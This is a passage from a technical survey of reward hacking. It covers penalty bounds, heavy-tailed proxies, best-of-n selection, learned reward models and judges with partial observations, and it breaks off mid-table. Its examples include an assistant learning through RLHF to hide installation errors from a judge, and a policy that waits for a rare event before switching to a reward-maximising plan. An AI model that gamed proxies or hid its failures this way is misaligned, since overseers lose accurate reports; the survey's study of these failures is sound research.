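Designers can train a policy to maximise the bound instead of the raw proxy. The bound is zero for the reference policy, so the policy that maximises it can't do worse than the reference, but it may not do any better. For every correlation strictly between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a task in which some policy improves both the proxy and true returns but no policy makes the bound positive. The bound also gives no guarantee for a policy that goes anywhere the reference never goes, because the divergence is then infinite.

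Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, look for the policy with the best true return in the worst case over every reward function that has correlation $r$ with the proxy. They solve for that worst case exactly, which gives a sharper bound:

$$G \ge r g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}.$$

In the example with a proxy gain of 0.4, the new bound raises the guaranteed true gain from 0.125 to 0.14. If the proxy gain is 0.5, the most that a divergence of 0.25 allows, the guaranteed true gain rises from 0.25 to 0.4. But both bounds are zero when $g = \sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$ and positive for larger $g$, so the new bound guarantees larger improvements without showing that any additional policy is an improvement.

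That condition is the early-stopping rule in another form. The correlation $r$ is the cosine of an angle, so $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ is the sine of that angle, and $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ is a distance that gives more weight to moves towards rarely visited states. Both guarantees hold when the proxy gain per unit of distance is at least the sine of the angle.

Liu and colleagues report better worst-case returns than the earlier method in five environments, as expected, since they optimise for worst-case returns. They also report higher average returns and less variation across a wide range of correlations. Their guarantee depends on the designer setting $r$ correctly.

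In experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues, penalising changes in how often the policy visits each state and action, instead of changes in its action probabilities, helped more than replacing KL with chi-squared. In one simulation, the policy controls a diabetic patient's insulin, and the proxy reward puts too much weight on saving money. The reference policy had a true return of about −72,600. With penalties on action probabilities, the return was slightly worse, at −73,400 for the best KL penalty and −74,800 for the best chi-squared one. With penalties on visits, the returns were −48,900 and −47,600 respectively. Giving slightly less insulin at each step hardly changes the action probabilities, but over time it takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives a single response, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent.

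These figures are for the penalty strength that worked best in each case. A designer who can't measure the true return can't choose the strength that way.

### Rare outputs with enormous scores

Developers of language models usually penalise KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of the probability ratio where chi-squared averages the ratio itself. The difference is largest for outputs that the reference almost never produces. Suppose some outputs have a proxy score of 1,000,000 and a total probability of $10^{-12}$ under the reference, and the trained policy moves 1 output in 10,000 onto them. Then:

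- The mean proxy score rises by $10^{-4} \times 10^6 = 100$.
- The KL divergence is about $10^{-4}\ln(10^{-4}/10^{-12}) - 10^{-4} \approx 0.0017$ nats (the unit for natural logarithms).
- The chi-squared divergence is about $(10^{-4})^2/10^{-12} = 10{,}000$.

The true value hardly changes, because 9,999 in 10,000 outputs stay the same and the rest are assumed to be useless rather than disastrous. A genuine improvement would be tiny by comparison, since 0.0017 nats could raise the mean score by only about 0.06 standard deviations if scores follow a normal distribution. The optimiser would also gain by moving more than 1 output in 10,000. Moving every output onto the million-point ones takes only 27.6 nats, so a penalty of one point per nat wouldn't prevent it.

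*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this. A distribution of scores is heavy-tailed if the chance of a score above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential in $t$. If the proxy's scores under the reference policy are heavy-tailed, then for any target mean score, however high, and any KL limit, however small, some policy reaches the target within the limit. Such a policy gives scores above $t$ a total probability of $c/t$, which raises the mean by about $c$ or more. Its KL divergence from the reference is at most roughly $(c/t)\ln(1/p_t)$, where $p_t$ is the reference's chance of a score above $t$. With heavy tails, $\ln(1/p_t)$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence shrinks to zero as $t$ increases. It doesn't shrink to zero with an exponential tail, because $\ln(1/p_t)$ then grows in proportion to $t$.

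If the true value has light tails, a policy's true return approaches the reference policy's as the KL divergence between them shrinks to zero, because a small divergence can only slightly change the average of a light-tailed quantity. Kwa and colleagues call it catastrophic Goodhart when the proxy return is unlimited but the true return is no better than with no training.

Chi-squared does better in the numerical example if the designer knows the correlation. Suppose the proxy equals the true score on ordinary outputs, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the million-point outputs have a true score of 0. Those outputs add $10^{-12} \times 10^{12} = 1$ to the proxy's variance, as much as all the ordinary outputs, so the correlation is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71. The proxy gain is then about 71 standard deviations, and the error can account for all of it. The bound is therefore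 zero, which equals the true gain.

But nobody could estimate that correlation by sampling. A designer who drew a million outputs from the reference would almost certainly see none of the million-point ones and would measure a correlation of $r = 1$. The penalty formula contains the factor $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, so the designer would set the penalty to zero.

With still heavier tails, limiting the chi-squared divergence fails too. If the chance of a score above $t$ falls as $t^{-1.5}$, the proxy has a finite mean but infinite variance, and in the construction by Kwa and colleagues both the chi-squared and KL divergences go to zero. The theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues doesn't cover this case, because the correlation isn't defined.

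Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found light ones. For one of the models, they also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best sequence they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raise mean reward by less than 0.03, which is very little reward for so much divergence. They couldn't search all possible sequences, so this is evidence about typical scores more than about the extreme tail. A designer can remove the problem of heavy tails by capping the reward, but a cap can create a new error. For example, financial returns are heavy-tailed, and a trading system with capped rewards would have no incentive to avoid huge losses.

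Light tails are not sufficient either. Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the KL penalty raises the true value without limit if the error and the true value both have light tails, the error is independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit. Independence matters here. Suppose the true value follows a standard normal distribution, and the proxy adds a normal error with variance 4 when the true value is between −1 and 1, and no error otherwise. The proxy is right on average at every true value. Yet extremely high scores come almost entirely from the range with errors, so selecting for them never pushes the average true value much above 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0. It should be 1, but the point stands.)

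Kwa and colleagues think that dependence between a reward model's errors and true quality explains why Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw true scores fall even though reward models seem to have light tails. If so, the KL penalty isn't what makes current training on human feedback work as well as it does. This seems consistent with the theorem, since nobody has shown that the errors of real reward models are independent of quality.

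### Choosing from samples

Instead of training a policy, a developer can use best-of-n, which means drawing $n$ responses from the reference and returning the one that a reward model scores highest. This can't raise the probability of any response by more than a factor of $n$, but a larger $n$ can still make the results worse.

Suppose 1% of a model's responses are worthless but score 1, and the rest are worth 0.9 and score 0.9. A single response has an average true value of 0.89. Among 100 responses, there is a 63% chance that at least one is worthless. Picking the highest-scoring response then selects a worthless one, so the average true value falls to 0.33.

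*Privacy Without Regret* (Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury, 2026) sets out the general theory, building partly on earlier work by Huang and colleagues. Let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's root-mean-square error on responses from the reference; in the example, $\varepsilon = 0.1$. In the worst case, the regret of best-of-n grows roughly as $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$. The square root appears because the average error in the selected response can grow with the square root of the chi-squared divergence, which for best-of-n is about $n/2$ when $n$ is large.

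No method that only samples and scores responses can avoid regret altogether. Suppose we want to match some better policy, and let $C$ be 1 plus the chi-squared divergence of that policy from the reference. For any such method, there is a true reward and a reward model with error $\varepsilon$ for which the regret is at least $\frac{1}{4}\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$. This bound is the same however many samples the method draws.

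Softened selection comes within a constant factor of the limit. Jain and colleagues add random noise of scale $\sigma$ to each score before picking the winner, which amounts to choosing each response with probability proportional to $e^{\text{score}/\sigma}$. They also wanted the noise to hide the data used to train the reward model. Their bound on regret contains a term $\sigma C$, from ignoring good information in the scores, and a term $\varepsilon^2/\sigma$, from trusting bad information. The best compromise is $\sigma = \varepsilon/\sqrt{C}$, which gives a regret of about $3\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$ when $n$ is large enough.

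In the example, matching a policy that never gives a worthless response requires a noise scale of about 0.1. The softened rule then returns a worthless response less than 3% of the time and keeps the average true value near 0.88, however many responses the developer draws. Without noise, the average true value would fall towards 0. The theorem assumes normally distributed errors, and a million-point score would make this rule fail, as it does a KL penalty, because $e^{\text{score}/\sigma}$ would be enormous. Jain and colleagues also describe a rule based on chi-squared, under which a response's weight grows only in proportion to its score. A million-point output with a base probability of $10^{-12}$ would then have a probability of about one in a million.

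In Jain and colleagues' tests on mathematics and general-knowledge questions, plain best-of-n got worse beyond some number of samples, but the softened versions didn't. Setting the noise correctly still requires knowing $\varepsilon$ and $C$, and the researchers admit that developers can't verify $C$ in practice.

A quantiliser, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, ranks outputs from a trusted distribution by proxy score and samples at random from the top fraction $q$, so only the order of the scores matters, not their size. It makes any output at most $1/q$ times as likely as before, so for any cost that is never negative, its expected cost is at most $1/q$ times the trusted distribution's. If the trusted distribution causes an accident once in a million tries, sampling from its top 1% causes one at most once in 10,000. The million-point outputs would have a probability of at most $10^{-10}$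 and would add at most 0.0001 to the mean proxy score.

Using this bound doesn't require knowing how the proxy goes wrong, but the bound is useful only if bad outputs are rare in the trusted distribution. In the example where 1% of responses are worthless, the top 1% consists entirely of those responses. The bound also weakens quickly over multiple steps. If a system samples from the top 1% separately at each of ten steps, the bound on its cost is $100^{10}$ times the trusted cost, which is too large to be useful. To keep the factor at 100, the system would have to sample from the top 1% of complete ten-step plans.

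### When the reference is an imitation

Keeping a system close to a reference policy is reassuring only if the reference is safe. For language models, the reference is typically a network trained to predict what people would write. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a capable system kept close to such a network may still act unlike the people the network imitates.

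Suppose people never take some action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1% because it hasn't seen enough data to rule it out. The KL divergence of the people from the imitator is only about 0.01 nats, so the imitation looks excellent. A trained policy that matches the imitator exactly, and so also takes the action 1% of the time, has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the people, because they never take that action.

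Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives shorter programs more weight. Any hypothesis that fits the data can be extended with an instruction to switch to a plan for getting nearly the maximum reward if a certain event occurs. If the event has never occurred, the extended hypothesis fits the data equally well. It has less weight only because its program is longer, and $k$ extra bits reduce the weight by a factor of at most $2^k$, so the imitator must keep giving the switch some probability. A trained policy that waits for the event and then makes the switch has a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most about $k$ bits, however long it follows the plan.

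Suppose $k$ is 200 bits, or about 139 nats. A system that takes 100,000 actions and is allowed an average of 0.01 nats per action has a total of 1,000 nats, which is more than enough. Collecting more data hardly helps, because Cohen and colleagues prove that as data accumulates, the complexity of the simplest event that has never happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

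The argument assumes an ideal imitator that no computer can run and a system clever enough to find the plan. Its conclusion is alarming only if nearly maximal reward requires something harmful. Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument by training a language model with a KL penalty towards Mixtral, an open model. They found that Mixtral tended not to give simple behaviours very low probability and that training exploited this. They described the result as "not catastrophic, but it is bad". The theorem needs policies with nearly maximal reward to be simple, and they acknowledge that the experiment doesn't show this.

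As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain. An earlier paper, *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), bounds the divergence of such an imitator from the person it imitates, which is the direction that matters for safety. The bound grows as $t^{2/3}$ over $t$ steps, so the average divergence per step falls towards zero, but the total may keep growing. The bound also assumes that a caution setting is lower than the weight the imitator initially gave to the person's actual policy, which a designer wouldn't know. The ideal version of this imitator is impossible to run, and Cohen and colleagues could not test it.

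### What closeness costs

Limiting how much harm a policy can do relative to the reference also limits how much good it can do. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality behind the chi-squared bound applies to the true reward as well as to the error, so a policy with a chi-squared divergence of 0.25 from the reference can improve the true return by at most half a standard deviation, even if the proxy is perfect. Likewise, if the reference finds an exceptionally good solution once in $10^{12}$ tries, sampling from its top 1% finds it at most once in $10^{10}$.

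How much this matters depends on how good the reference policy already is. Laidlaw and colleagues also trained policies directly on the true reward, which shows how much improvement was possible. The best penalised policies achieved about 85% of that improvement in the traffic and insulin simulators, but only about 21% in a simulator of pandemic restrictions.

The unknown quantities are a more serious problem, because the designer needs them to decide how far training can safely go. The early-stopping rule depends on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, the chi-squared bound on their correlation, and softened selection on the reward model's error. All three describe the proxy's relation to a true reward that nobody can write down. A quantiliser instead depends on the rate of harm under the trusted distribution, which is just as hard to measure for very rare harms. Designers can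 still use these methods with cautious guesses, but the guarantee no longer applies if a guess is too optimistic.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, take a different approach for cases where no good reference policy exists. They train a policy on the proxy, ask people to compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy, learn a correction to the proxy from the answers, and repeat. The reference is only used for comparison, so it can be mediocre, and the final policy doesn't have to stay near it. They prove that, if there are finitely many states and actions and the true return is a weighted sum of known features, the total regret of a version of the method grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. But early policies can still hack the proxy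 badly, and people have to see them do it before they can correct the reward. That is acceptable in a simulator, provided that people can tell which behaviour is better.

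## Rewards learned from human judgements

Designers who can't write down a good reward can try to learn one from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, developers train a reward model to predict their choices, and the system then trains on the reward model's scores. Developers usually assume that a judge prefers output $A$ to output $B$ with probability

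$$\sigma\big(\beta(G_A-G_B)\big), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $G_A$ and $G_B$ are the total true rewards of the two outputs and $\beta$ measures how reliable the judge is. With $\beta = 1$, the judge picks the better output 73% of the time if the two differ by 1, and 95% of the time if they differ by 3.

Learning a reward from human judgements can fail in two ways. The reward model can be accurate on its data and still be a bad target for training. The data may also fit several rewards that favour different behaviour, and more data of the same kind will not distinguish between them.

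### Low average error and high regret

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 possible answers to a question, all equally common in the reward model's data. One answer is worthless and the other 999 are worth 0.9. The reward model scores the 999 correctly but gives the worthless answer a perfect 1. Its average error is 0.001, so it would do very well on any test drawn from the same data. But a policy that maximises the score gives the worthless answer every time.

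In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Lukas Fluri and colleagues (2025) call this error-regret mismatch. Given an error bound $\varepsilon$ and a regret bound $L$, they define a data distribution as safe if every reward model with an average error of at most $\varepsilon$ produces a policy with regret below $L$ when optimised.

Any distribution that covers every state and action is safe for a small enough $\varepsilon$. The case of single answers shows how small. For a bad answer to outscore the best one, the errors on the two must add up to at least the difference in their true values. The average error is then at least that difference times the probability of the rarer answer. So regret stays below $L$ if

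$$\varepsilon < L \times (\text{probability of the rarest answer}).$$

With 1,000 equally common answers and $L = 0.1$, the average error must be below 0.0001. For the 125 trillion possible three-word texts in the earlier example, it must be below $10^{-15}$, even if the data cover them all evenly. Fluri and colleagues prove a similar bound for tasks with many steps, show that it is close to tight, and conclude that meeting it would often take an infeasible amount of training.

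If $\varepsilon$ stays fixed instead, a distribution is unsafe whenever some policy has regret of at least $L$ and all the behaviour it produces makes up at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data. In the chatbot example, the designers could prevent this by making the worthless answer 5% of the data. Scoring that answer as perfect would then produce an average error of 0.05, which they would notice.

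But this requires knowing which answers are bad, and there may be too many of them. If 1,000 answers are worthless, at least one must have a probability of 0.001 or less, so no data distribution is safe for $\varepsilon = 0.001$. Fluri and colleagues think this is realistic for chatbots, because a harmful answer can be written in a huge number of styles, such as with a cat emoji in place of every space. They also derive an exact test for safety when nothing restrains the optimiser, but running it requires knowing the true reward.

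Developers usually restrain the optimiser by penalising distance from a reference policy. If the reward model were exact, the penalised policy would have a higher true return than the reference, unless the reference was already the best compromise between return and penalty, because only a higher return could make up for the penalty. This remains true if the data cover everything and the error is small enough. But for a fixed error, the penalty may not help. With a KL penalty of 0.1 points per nat, the best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{\text{score}/0.1}$ and rescales. In the chatbot example, the worthless answer's probability then rises only from 0.1% to 0.27%, which is harmless. If the reward model gives that answer a score of 2, however, its probability rises to 98%, even though the average error is only 0.002.

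Overrating a rarer answer adds even less to the average error. A worthless answer with a reference probability of one in a million needs a score of only 3 to reach a probability of 99.9%, and this adds just 0.000003 to the average error. The amount by which the score must be exaggerated grows with the logarithm of the answer's rarity, while the effect on the average error shrinks in proportion to the answer's probability. Fluri and colleagues prove a corresponding result for RLHF. If the reference policy has a sufficiently rare bad answer to every prompt, then some reward model predicts human comparisons almost perfectly and still leads KL-penalised training to high regret.

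These are worst-case results. A distribution counts as unsafe if even one bad reward model is possible, however unlikely training is to produce it, and neural networks often do better than the worst case. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge this and call their results "weak evidence" that current methods aren't ready for high-stakes use. They also suggest that error-regret mismatch might explain why jailbreaks (prompts that get a chatbot to break its rules) are so hard to remove. This is a conjecture, since the theorems show only that such flawed reward models exist. Their existence does mean that low error on held-out data is not enough to certify a reward model as safe to optimise.

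### Repairing a reward with further comparisons

The mismatch arises because training moves the policy towards outputs that were rare in the data. One remedy is to ask people about those outputs and train again. The repair method of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, described earlier, does this with comparisons against a reference policy. In the chatbot example, people would see the worthless answer in the first round and reject it. When a comparison contradicts the proxy, the method favours lowering the score of the rejected behaviour over raising the score of the preferred one, because most known cases of reward hacking come from rewards that are too high for some behaviour.

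The theorem on total regret assumes that the true return is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, so comparing two answers also gives information about others. If each correction instead fixed only the rejected answer, correcting 1,000 overrated answers could take 1,000 rounds. The theorem also assumes that people choose according to the logistic rule above and that the designer knows limits on the size of the features and weights. Under these assumptions, total regret over $T$ rounds grows roughly as $d\sqrt{T}$.

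The constant in this bound can be huge. It includes the inverse slope of $\sigma$ at the largest possible weighted sum. If that sum is 10, the inverse slope is about 22,000. People almost always choose correctly between options that far apart, so it's hard to infer the size of the difference from their choices. The theorem also requires an exploration step, in which people sometimes compare the two policies whose difference is most uncertain. That step is intractable for large neural networks, so the regret bound doesn't apply to the experiments, which leave it out.

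Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove a second theorem without the exploration step. If retraining on the corrected reward leaves the policy unchanged, that policy is at least as good as the reference. The theorem assumes that judges never make mistakes and that they compare every possible run of one policy with every possible run of the other. It also assumes that they ignore luck, judging each run by how much its choices gave up compared with the best available ones, and that the corrected reward agrees with every comparison.

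The theorem holds because the unchanged policy is optimal under the corrected reward, so that reward ranks each of the policy's runs at least as high as any run of the reference. This ranking is correct because the corrected reward matches the judges' rankings, and the judges are right. However, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the policy ever stops changing.

In the experiments, simulated judges made random errors and compared total rewards, so they didn't meet these conditions either. The method still matched or beat every alternative by the end in all four environments, even when the reference policy was random. But in the insulin simulator, results eventually got worse when training on the repaired reward ran longer than it had during the repair process. The comparisons had corrected the reward only for behaviour that earlier policies had explored.

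### What perfect data leave open

Even with unlimited data and a perfect fit, a learner can't distinguish between two rewards that produce exactly the same data. This is harmless if both rewards also lead to the same policy. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which differences between rewards can't be determined from each kind of data, assuming that the learner knows how people produce the data.

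| Data | What remains open | Harmless in the same environment? | Harmless if the environment changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour of a perfect agent | Any change that keeps the best actions best | Yes | No |
| Behaviour with logistic errors | Potential shaping, and how a reward depends on where an action leads | Yes | No |
| Comparisons of whole runs with logistic errors | Potential shaping, and rewards for events that can't happen | Yes | Yes, unless those events become possible |
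| Comparisons of whole runs without errors | Also the scale of the rewards, and sometimes their spacing | Not always | No |

Potential shaping, as described earlier, never changes which policy is best.

A learner can infer more about rewards from judges who sometimes make mistakes than from judges who never do. If a judge prefers $A$ to $B$ 73% of the time and $A$ to $C$ 95% of the time, the learner can use the assumed formula to calculate that the reward for $A$ is 1 higher than for $B$ and 3 higher than for $C$. A perfect judge would prefer $A$ every time in both cases, which reveals only the order. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 would then fit the comparisons as well as rewards of 10, 1 and 0, although the two sets rank some mixtures of outcomes in opposite orders, as in the earlier three-action example. The advantage of imperfect judges depends on their errors following the assumed formula exactly,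 and on enough repeated comparisons to measure each percentage.

The problem with changed environments arises when a reward depends on an action's outcome. Suppose a delivery robot crosses a bridge, and the parcel stays dry half the time. The true reward is 2 for a dry parcel and 0 for a wet one. Watching someone who chooses well reveals at most that crossing is worth 1 on average, so a reward of 0 for dry and 2 for wet fits equally well. If a better bridge keeps parcels dry 90% of the time, crossing is worth 1.8 under the true reward but 0.2 under the reversed one.

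Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem can be arbitrarily severe. The learned reward can fit the old data and still give any average value to each action whose consequences have changed. The theorem applies to any data that depend only on the average value of each action. It does not hold if rewards depend only on the state and the action, and comparisons that show the state of the parcel avoid the problem. Data from several environments would also help, since watching people use both bridges would show which parcels they prefer.

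### When nobody knows how people err

All of this assumes that the learner knows how people's choices depend on what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person as a reward together with a planner, a rule that turns any reward into behaviour and so includes all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. Their argument has five steps:

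1. Suppose the observer already knows how the person would act in every situation, so further observation can't help.
2. Any reward fits this behaviour if we combine it with a suitable planner. For example, the planner may ignore the reward and always produce the same behaviour.
3. So behaviour alone doesn't limit the reward at all. Whatever policy the observer chooses, some reward that fits the behaviour gives it at least half of the largest possible regret.
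4. Choosing the simplest explanation, meaning the one with the shortest computer program, doesn't help, because some absurd explanations are about as short as any explanation can be.
5. The explanation that people would find reasonable is probably longer.

Someone who always orders tea and never coffee might want tea and choose well, might want coffee and always choose what they want least, or might have no preferences and follow a habit. A helpful assistant would bring tea in the first case and coffee in the second, and in the third either drink would be fine.

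The fourth step uses the fact that every explanation has to reproduce the behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. Given that description, a few more lines are enough to encode "this person has no preferences and does this" or "this person's only goal is to do this". The anti-rational explanation is just as short, because if a planner $p$ and a reward $R$ explain the behaviour, so do the reward $-R$ and a planner that reverses the sign of its reward before applying $p$.

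The last step is the weakest, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it only as a conjecture. They point out that a reasonable explanation has to specify biases in great detail. In one experiment, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. People also disagree about what counts as rational, and nobody has found a simple method of separating desires from mistakes. This shows that the reasonable explanation is complicated, but so is anything that reproduces human behaviour. If desires and biases actually produce the behaviour, describing them might be the shortest way to describe it. The same argument also seems to count against using simplicity to find the laws of physics, since someone could put the whole history of the universe into its initial conditions and leave the laws empty. Yet most scientists still trust simplicity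 to help find those laws.

The sign reversal doesn't depend on the conjecture. If the reversal makes the program 10 bits longer, the usual weighting of programs makes the reversed explanation about 1,000 times less likely. But the number of extra bits depends on the programming language, and it could be zero in a language where minimising is as easy to write as maximising. Program length is therefore an unreliable basis for deciding whether someone wants a thing or its opposite.

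Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that learning from people requires normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what people want or how rational they are that no observation can supply. People constantly make such assumptions about each other, and often make the same ones. The logistic rule is also a normative assumption. It excludes the anti-rational explanation because, under it, judges choose the better option more often than not. So the argument doesn't rule out learning from human judgements, but the data can't fully check the assumption that the learning depends on.

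In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) find that when a system infers a reward from human behaviour, very mild errors in its model of the human can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that the standard models aren't robust to a wrong discount rate or to wrong beliefs about how the world works.

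Suppose a person discounts rewards by 5% per step, but the learner assumes 1%. The person can have a prize worth 10 now or one worth 20 after 20 steps. To the person, the later prize is worth $20 \times 0.95^{20} \approx 7.2$ now, so they usually take the first. If the learner knows that the first prize is worth 10 and infers the 7.2 from the person's choices, it will calculate that the later prize is worth $7.2/0.99^{20} \approx 8.8$ when received, rather than 20. If both prizes then become available immediately, the learner will pick the one worth 10 over the one worth 20.

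### Judges who see only part of what happened

Judges can also go wrong because they didn't see everything. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies a judge who sees partial observations, forms beliefs about what probably happened, and compares outputs by their expected reward under those beliefs. RLHF then trains the system to maximise how good its behaviour looks to the judge.

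In the main example, an assistant installs software and the judge sees only a log. The assistant can add a command that hides error messages. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 6, a failure with a visible error −5, a hidden failure −7, and not trying 0. If the log is empty, the judge thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the assistant didn't try, and so values an empty log at −0.7.

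| Policy | True return | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|
| Don't install | 0 | −0.7 |
| Install and show errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Install and hide errors | −0.5 | 2.65 |

RLHF therefore teaches the assistant to hide errors, which is worse than not installing the software at all. Showing errors would look better only if the judge put the chance of a hidden failure above 71%. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the policy looks better because it makes the judge overestimate it more.

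A judge can also make the opposite mistake of being too suspicious. Suppose a successful installation is worth 6 to the user and normally leaves the log empty, but the assistant can also print a long report, whose clutter reduces that value to 5. If the judge thinks an empty log means success only half the time, it values the quiet installation at 3 and the verbose one at 5. The assistant therefore learns to print the report, and the user gets 5 instead of 6. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, meaning that a policy sacrifices true return to stop the judge underestimating it. They compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

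They prove that at least one of these failures must occur whenever RLHF prefers the wrong policy, provided that what the judge sees depends only on what happened, with no randomness. Let $E^+$ be a policy's average overestimation and $E^-$ its average underestimation. Then

$$J_{\text{apparent}} = J_{\text{true}} + E^+ - E^-.$$

The policy that looks best has a higher apparent return but a lower true return than the policy that is best, so its $E^+ - E^-$ must be higher. Either its $E^+$ is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its $E^-$ is lower, which is overjustification. The proof doesn't require the system to intend to deceive anyone. It assumes unlimited data and full optimisation, and it doesn't establish how large the loss is.

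A judge who knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly would not have this problem. In the first example, such a judge would know that the assistant hides its errors and would read an empty log as a failure, so the apparent return of hiding would be −0.5, its true value. Such a judge is unrealistic, since they could estimate the policy's return without looking at the log. A more practical approach is to keep the imperfect judge but correct for the judge's beliefs when learning the reward.

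That sometimes works. In the example with the long report, knowing the judge's beliefs is enough to recover the true return. In the first example it isn't, because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors. If the judge thinks that hiding was switched on in 10% of successes, the feedback reveals only that

$$0.9 \times (\text{value with hiding off}) + 0.1 \times (\text{value with hiding on}) = 6.$$

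The true values are 6 and 6, but 0 and 60 fit the feedback just as well, and an assistant trained on those values would always hide errors. In general, a change to the return doesn't affect the feedback if it averages to zero under the judge's beliefs for every possible observation.

Lang and colleagues tested the correction with simulated judges in four cases where ordinary RLHF failed. It produced the best policy in three, but they attribute one of those successes to luck because, in theory, the feedback in that case did not determine the return. They also prove that when the feedback does determine the return, small errors in the beliefs assumed for the judges cause only small errors in the result. This does not contradict Skalse and Abate, because the bound weakens without limit as the feedback comes closer to leaving the return undetermined, and it covers errors about what judges believe,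 not about how they choose.

Outside toy examples, nobody can write down a judge's beliefs about every possible course of events, and people don't have beliefs that detailed. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what judges expect about the few features that matter, or combining judgements that are easy to collect with some harder ones based on full information. Other researchers try to help the judge see more, for example by having two systems debate.

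### Systems that stay uncertain about the reward

Each of these failures is worse if the system treats the learned or written reward as the true reward rather than as evidence about it. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environments they had in mind. The system infers which true rewards would make the written one a sensible choice in those environments, and stays uncertain about which of them is correct.

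Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot whose designer tested it on grass and dirt and never thought of lava. The written reward ignores lava, but a reward that heavily penalises it would have produced the same behaviour in every test. The robot should therefore be uncertain how bad lava is. This uncertainty alone doesn't keep it safe. Suppose the true reward for crossing lava could be −10, 0 or +10 with equal probability, and crossing saves 2 points of travel time. Crossing gains 2 points on average, so a robot that maximises expected reward walks into the lava. A cautious robot goes round because crossing loses 8 points in the worst case. They therefore combine this inference with risk-averse planning, and in their simulations the robot avoids the lava.

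Inverse reward design assumes that the written reward works well in the training environment. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that this assumption fails in the environments they study. In the traffic simulator, cars rewarded for average speed block the on-ramps during training. Inverse reward design would treat the designer's choice of that reward as evidence that blocking the ramps is acceptable.

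Assistance games extend the idea to a continuing interaction. In the original version, from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a human and a robot share a reward that only the human knows. Both know the prior probability of each possible reward. Both gain when the robot learns what the human wants, so neither needs a separate incentive to teach or to learn.

Suppose the tidying robot finds papers on the floor that are equally likely to be rubbish or important. Binning rubbish is worth 1, binning important papers is worth −20, and asking the human first subtracts 0.1. Binning the papers without asking is worth −9.5 on average. If the human's answer is always right, asking is worth $0.5 \times 1 - 0.1 = 0.4$ on average, so the robot asks. It gets credit only for doing what the human wants, not for approval itself, which removes the incentive to collect approval that a rater's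 score would create.

The difficulty is interpreting the nod, because what a robot learns from an action depends on the human's whole policy, including what the human would have done if they had wanted something else (*Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, 2026). In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) solve assistance games without assuming that the human is rational, and exponentially reduce the computation required. But the robot still needs a correct model of how the human behaves.

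Uncertainty about the reward gives little protection if the model is wrong. Suppose the robot assumes that nods are right 99% of the time, but the user is busy and nods at everything. After one nod, the robot puts the probability that the papers are important at 1% and expects to gain 0.79 by binning them. The true expected value is still −9.5. Asking again makes the robot's error worse, because after three nods its odds that the papers are rubbish are almost a million to one. Armstrong and Mindermann also note that a wrong model can lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence.

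The robot could also be uncertain about the human. If it starts with a 10% probability that the user nods at everything, its estimate of the chance that the papers are important never falls below 9%, however often the user nods, so binning them is never worth the risk. But the robot also won't bin them when the user is paying attention and really does want them gone. The user's nods can't establish whether 10% is the right figure, because a user who nods at everything behaves almost exactly like one who reliably wants the papers binned.

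## Whether rewards measured in the world solve the problem

A designer who distrusts human judges can stop asking them whether the behaviour was good and reward the system for what happens afterwards. A reward of this kind is a grounded signal. It comes from events or measurements in the world, or from a formal check, instead of from a person's judgement of the behaviour. Such signals avoid some human errors but leave gaps of their own:

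| Signal | Human error that it avoids | Gap that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements, such as steps, profit or carbon dioxide | Wrongly predicting what will work | The quantity is only part of the goal, and it can rise without the goal |
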